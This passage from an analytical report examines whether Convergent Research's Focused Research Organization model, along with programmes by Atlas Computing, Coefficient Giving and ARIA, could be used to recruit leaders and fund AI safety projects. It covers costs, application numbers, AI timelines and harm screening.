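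Model security is partly a private good, since a company that spends billions training a model does not want a competitor to steal it. Under Convergent's rule, a company that is willing to do this work should do it itself. An FRO makes more sense for something that no single company would share, such as a design that smaller developers could also use.

#### Planning without a physics of intelligence

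Marblestone's explanation of why some problems are hard to roadmap applies to much of AI safety. He writes that "we don't have a 'physics' of intelligence" like the one we have for electromagnetism, though he adds "yet". An engineer designing a brain scanner can calculate how much light will pass through tissue, but nobody can calculate how much training would make an AI system honest, or prove from general laws that a given method can't work.

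Some safety problems avoid this difficulty because they depend on ordinary physics and computing rather than on a theory of intelligence. Suppose a developer wants to stop thieves from copying a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, take up one terabyte. If the building's only outside connection can send one megabyte per second, copying the whole file takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The security team then knows roughly how long it has to notice the theft, and what could break the defence, such as compression that shrinks the file tenfold or an employee who carries out a disk. A technical roadmap should find limits of this kind.

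Marblestone evidently thinks that safety can be planned, because his reading list includes several documents about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he lists under agenda-setting manifestos, proposes to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within a safety specification, given a model of the world it acts in. He also lists Lauren Greenspan's writing on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He mentions in his guide that Greenspan and her co-authors see safety cases as something people from different disciplines can work on together, and so as a basis for larger projects.

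Both approaches replace a vague question about intelligence with a narrower claim about one system in one setting. This helps most where the setting is well understood. Engineers already have equations for temperature and pressure in a chemical reactor, so a proof that an AI system controlling the reactor won't let it overheat could be meaningful. For a system that advises millions of people, the model of the world would have to include how they respond, which brings back most of the original difficulty.

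Marblestone files both under manifestos, not under technical roadmaps, which have to identify the limits on every route. The safety-related entry he does count as a technical roadmap, *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general capabilities could come from many limited AI services instead of one independent agent. This is closer to conceptual analysis than to a plan that 20 engineers could follow. So his list shows that people can organise ambitious safety research, but it does not yet contain a safety roadmap as concrete as the one for recording a mouse's brain.

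The conceptual work still needs funding, but the more open-ended institutes that Rodriques wants, or grants to individuals, would suit it better than an FRO. A good answer might later give an FRO something to build.

### What people have tried so far

Convergent is interested in AI safety but has produced little in the field so far. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in autumn 2025 that they were investigating how FROs could help with controlling AI systems and with cybersecurity. The ARIA subjects open to applicants for the founder residency included the mathematics of safe AI. The one resident team working directly on AI safety, which focuses on hardware for governing AI, has had no public launch.

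None of the 12 FROs that Convergent has launched in America and Britain is plainly a safety project. CHI-FRO's models of the human mind could conceivably help an AI system predict what people want, but safety is not a stated goal of the project, so it shouldn't count as a precedent without better evidence. Lean is closer to being a safety project, but Convergent chose it mainly for mathematics.

#### Atlas Computing

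Atlas Computing has gone furthest in applying a process like Convergent's to AI risk. It formed in October 2023 and raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. It started with two staff, Miyazono and the software lead Daniel Windham, who planned to build prototypes related to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

Much of Atlas's early work had a definable output. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, Miyazono and Windham were to develop an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications for computer code. Atlas also received money to look for ideas. According to Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $100,000 grant for exploring topics in technical AI safety and developing project proposals. The grant, about 1% of the cost of a $10 million project, is a useful precedent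 for paying someone to find out what to build.

In summer 2025, Miyazono became a research fellow at Convergent. He told Atlas Computing's supporters that his projects on formal verification and hardware governance made more sense at the scale of an FRO. Convergent Research's *Evan Miyazono* still lists him as a fellow working on bottlenecks in AI security. According to Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, he has been working with Convergent to design an FRO that would build tools for formal specifications. Convergent does not list this FRO among those it has launched.

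Meanwhile, Atlas changed its aim from building prototypes to making it easy for specialists to take on neglected problems. Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*, announced a public list of possible new organisations that November. By February 2026, he had about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone and was hiring people to turn such problems into projects. His plan was to start from a problem, design the solution most likely to succeed, and only then recruit the right people.

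Atlas has since advertised for founders too. Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder* describes a programme that would help a specialist turn a rough direction into a fundable plan, beginning with the security of AI infrastructure. A job site also listed this advertisement under Convergent's name, as it did the one for field strategists described earlier, though that job is at Atlas. The two organisations are evidently close, so Atlas's programme is better seen as an offshoot of Convergent's approach than as independent confirmation of it.

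Atlas's advertisement also shares whole sentences with Coefficient's. Atlas names Coefficient as a funder its founders might pitch, and both organisations' plans begin with AI security. Neither organisation explains the relationship. Their plans may reflect a single judgement that AI security is the best place to start, rather than two independent ones.

The table compares their terms with those of the British residency.

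| | UK founder residency | Navigators Incubator | Atlas's founder programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to develop a plan | Six months, part time | Six months to two years, usually full time | Six months to two years |
| Pay | £20,000 in total | Current salary, up to a cap | $150,000 to $250,000 a year, sometimes more |
| Funding the founders hope for | £10 million to £14 million | $10 million or more | About $10 million |
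| Commitment to fund the results | ARIA planned to fund one or two | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Neither of the newer programmes has public results. They show that organisations close to the problem think this approach is worth trying, but they don't yet show that it produces good leads.

#### Donors who already know both fields

Several of the funders Convergent Research lists are interested in AI safety: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation. They may have given to Convergent for other reasons. Coefficient, for example, also funds science unrelated to AI. But a safety lead would at least not have to explain to them what an FRO is.

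A good deal of money is available. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025 and wants junior grantmakers to help plan new organisations. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes resilience to increasingly capable AI as the OpenAI Foundation's next major programme. But a project that checks what AI companies are doing would have to think hard about accepting the foundation's money, because the foundation is tied to one of those companies.

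### How the steps would change

The following is inference from Convergent's experience and the newer programmes' published terms. Nobody has tested the full procedure on AI safety.

**Project leads should map gaps before recruiting.** In AI safety, the intended users are often outside the field, such as a regulator or the head of security at an AI company. A surveyor should ask these users, as well as researchers, what evidence would make them delay a release or change how they protect a model. Atlas has a good version of this step. Its field strategists need experts to confirm that a project is plausible and decision-makers to confirm that it would change what they do. The strategists must also identify a likely funder and the skills the founder would need. If no decision-maker will say a tool would matter, the project should probably stop before anyone leaves a job for it.

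**Leads can come from outside the safety field.** In the field strategist advertisement listed under Convergent Research's name, Atlas says that most of its projects don't need the risk-seeking young generalists whom venture capitalists like. It prefers people who have spent a decade or more doing very similar work. Coefficient Giving likewise wants people who have secured government systems, hardware companies or large data centres, and treats earlier work on catastrophic risk as a bonus. This makes sense for projects that are mostly engineering, because learning to design chips, for example, takes much longer than learning why AI governance matters.

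Selection should then rely less on polished proposals and more on references from people who have worked with the candidate. The safety organisations in the MATS interviews already trust such references most. But the former colleagues of a security engineer from a defence contractor may be unknown in AI safety, so somebody has to call them and ask specific questions, such as whether the candidate ever cancelled a project and who would work for them again.

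**Paying candidates to test the idea.** Coefficient's terms suit this better than the British residency's because they cover coding tools and computing as well as a salary, so a founder can test the most doubtful part of a plan full time. For a hardware project, this might mean buying a few chips and paying a specialist to attack a prototype. For an evaluation dataset, it might mean writing 50 test tasks and checking whether two expert graders agree on the answers.

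A well-paid founder may be content to plan for two years without deciding whether to launch. Atlas encourages founders to finish early, but a written test at six months would be firmer. The founder and funder could agree at the start on a result that would end the project.

**It helps to pair a researcher with an operator.** Convergent prefers teams with both research and operational skills. This probably matters even more in AI safety, where experienced operators are scarce too. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations often have to choose between juniors who care about the mission and seniors who don't. They can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but research programme managers need to understand it.

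A founding team could divide the work the same way. The technical founder would know the risk, while the operator could come from any industry and learn the rest during the paid period. Coefficient Giving accepts teams of up to three. Introducing possible partners several months before they have to commit would help, but the British call's timetable did not allow this.

**Leads of safety projects should screen for harm more than once**, because these projects can be dangerous in ways that a well-meaning founder may overlook. Atlas gives the example of pairing an AI system that finds security flaws with another that fixes them. The first would be a powerful weapon for anyone who stole it. Atlas prefers formal verification, because proving that new software is correct doesn't require finding the flaws in the old version.

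A public dataset for testing whether AI can help make a biological weapon might teach people how to make one. Monitoring built into chips could help a government spy on legitimate users. A company with a method for controlling untrustworthy AI could release a system it would otherwise have held back. The screen should therefore cover who will have access to the output and what they will feel free to do once they have it. It should take place before the programme pays a candidate, when the design is complete, and before release.

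**ARIA's approach of committing money before the call seems better than Coefficient's or Atlas's.** Promising every participant $10 million would be unwise, but a funder could set aside money for a stated number of projects and publish the conditions for receiving it. A senior engineer deciding whether to leave a secure job would then know whether the main risk was the idea or the donor's willingness to fund it.

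Coefficient Giving and Atlas offer help to people whose projects fail. Coefficient would also be pleased if a participant started a team inside an existing organisation, joined one, or founded a company. This is worth copying because founders can more easily admit that a project shouldn't be an FRO, or shouldn't exist, if admitting it doesn't leave them unemployed.

### How many applications five leads would need

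The British residency gives a rough basis for planning. Suppose a funder wants five safety projects, each with one lead, and the same proportions hold.

| Stage | UK cohort | Scaled to five leads |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 90 to 100 | 225 to 250 |
| Teams developing a plan | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| Funded projects | 2 | 5 |

Coefficient's technical safety team gave at least $150 million in 2025. Five grants of $10 million each would cost $50 million, or about a third of that. Five FROs at $35 million each, the midpoint of the usual American range, would cost $175 million, which is more than that minimum. A funder probably has to start with smaller projects or find partners.

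Developing the plans would also cost more than in Britain. If the programme paid 13 teams of two founders $200,000 per founder for a year, salaries would total $5.2 million. British-style stipends for the same people would total £520,000, or about $700,000. The extra spending seems worthwhile if it prevents even one bad $10 million project, or persuades one excellent engineer to apply who could not have worked evenings for six months.

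The figure of 250 applications is very uncertain because it rests on only two successes in 100 applications. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so finding five leads could take from about 70 to about 2,000 applications. ARIA's limit of two awards may also have lowered the British rate. If all five resident teams had deserved funding and a funder with more money had been available, 100 applications would have produced five leads.

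It's unclear whether the safety field could supply 250 serious applications. Some fellowships receive thousands of applications for each cohort, but most of those applicants are early in their careers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded a safety organisation. The same rate among the 2,000 or more fellows finishing in 2026 would soon produce at least 200 new founders, but the actual rate will probably be lower because MATS is unusually prestigious. Starting a three-person research group is also very different from running a team of 20 engineers.

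Coefficient Giving tells AI security applicants they would be among a very small pool of qualified people. If that pool contains 300 people, a call is unlikely to attract 250 of them. ARIA's call could draw on fields from neuroscience to plant biology, though its winners had to launch in Britain. Accepting people from many countries would help a safety call, but Coefficient does not sponsor visas and some security work requires a particular citizenship.

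Approaching people directly could need far fewer applications. Atlas expects a senior field strategist to develop three to five possible organisations at once, over roughly three to five months. At four projects every four months, one strategist would develop 15 in 15 months. If a third of these found both a founder and a funder, they would yield five leads. The one-third is a guess, and Atlas has not shown that anyone can work at this pace. But the comparison suggests doing both, with strategists approaching specialists by name and an open call reaching people the strategists would not have thought of.

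### Whether AI will outpace a five-year plan

If a call for AI safety projects opened in January 2027 and followed the British timetable of just under 15 months, the projects would launch in about April 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets that target, the system would exist before the teams had hired their first engineers.

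Companies miss targets, and forecasts vary widely. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six months before a five-year project launched in April 2028 would end. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, based on a demanding definition and the assumption that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. It would be reckless to adopt a plan that makes sense only if the latest of these dates is right, but assuming the earliest would rule out most hardware work.

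A shorter plan is more likely to finish before AI progress overtakes it. If there is a 25% chance each year that AI progress makes the rest of a plan pointless, a five-year plan has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of reaching its end unaffected, and a two-year plan has a 56% chance. A team that releases something useful every six months also loses much less when AI progress overtakes its plan than one that saves everything for the final year.

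Rapid AI progress would hurt some projects more than others. A fixed set of test questions becomes useless once every model answers them all correctly, so a team should mainly build a way to produce new tests. Verification tools could become more valuable, because AI would write more code that nobody has checked. Automated researchers might also do much of an FRO's engineering. The people MATS interviewed expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. That would favour small teams with experienced leads, provided the leads have the authority to cut back the plan when the work becomes easier.

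Selection would also have to be faster. A funder could keep a list of mapped projects ready, accept candidates all year, and release the first $1 million within weeks. Convergent's adaptable milestones would be a better model here than its timetable.

### What it costs to take leads from elsewhere

AI companies can outbid a nonprofit for many of the people it needs. Atlas's normal maximum of $250,000 is well below what Convergent paid the chief executives of Cultivarium and EvE Bio, and neither of those FROs works on AI. Matching company salaries would quickly use up a small grant. At $350,000 per person per year, $10 million pays for ten people for almost three years. If five of the ten cost twice as much, the money lasts less than two years.

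A nonprofit can respond by paying a few essential people well and recruiting the rest from places where salaries are lower, such as universities and government agencies. It can also offer work that a company would not allow, such as publicly criticizing that company's security. This won't persuade everyone, and a project that needs a dozen of the best-paid machine learning engineers to succeed probably shouldn't be a nonprofit.

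Founders can also leave for reasons other than pay. Atlas says Jason Gross ran formal verification experiments for it, found that current AI was good enough for meaningful progress, and then left to start Theorem Labs. If the work continues there, his move may not have set AI safety back much, but Atlas would need someone else to lead its own version.

Starting new organisations could make the shortage of supervisors worse. If a senior researcher who supervises five juniors leaves to found an FRO, they will spend the first year on budgets and hiring, and the juniors will need another supervisor. The new organisation may eventually train more than five people, but only if it succeeds. This is a strong reason to recruit founders from outside safety research, since the field loses nothing when they leave their jobs. It is also a reason to ask, before approaching someone already in the field,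 who would take over their students and projects.

Sometimes the senior researcher should stay in their current job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. A project could have an experienced manager as its chief executive and have the researcher advise one day a week. Convergent would normally want the person with the idea to commit full time, but that rule may be too demanding for a field with so few senior people.

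### Choosing leaders or making them

The newer programmes select heavily for people who can already lead. Coefficient expects every participant to be exceptional. Atlas Computing looks for people who could do the work to some extent without its help, and who have experience getting others to work towards a common goal. It also discourages anyone who wants clear instructions. In Britain, Wasik was already an experienced founder. A programme that counts such people as new leaders is taking credit for much that happened before they joined.

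A programme for leads of AI safety projects may be useful even if it teaches them very little. If a security engineer with ten years of management experience would otherwise have stayed at a cloud computing company, bringing her into AI safety adds a lead to the field. Because this benefit depends on what she would have done otherwise, a funder could ask every finalist about their alternative plans before making a decision, and later check what the rejected ones did. If most of them were leading safety projects a year later, the programme would mainly be helping people do what they had already planned.

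Developing people who would not otherwise become leaders takes longer and probably happens inside the projects. Each funded team could have two deputies who run part of the work, manage a few people and attend meetings with donors. Five projects would give ten people experience that a three-month fellowship can't provide. Some of them would be ready to lead within two or three years, and their colleagues could describe first-hand how they handled a failed test or a difficult hire. This would cost far less than founding ten more organisations and be more realistic than expecting an incubator to turn a promising researcher into a chief executive in six months.
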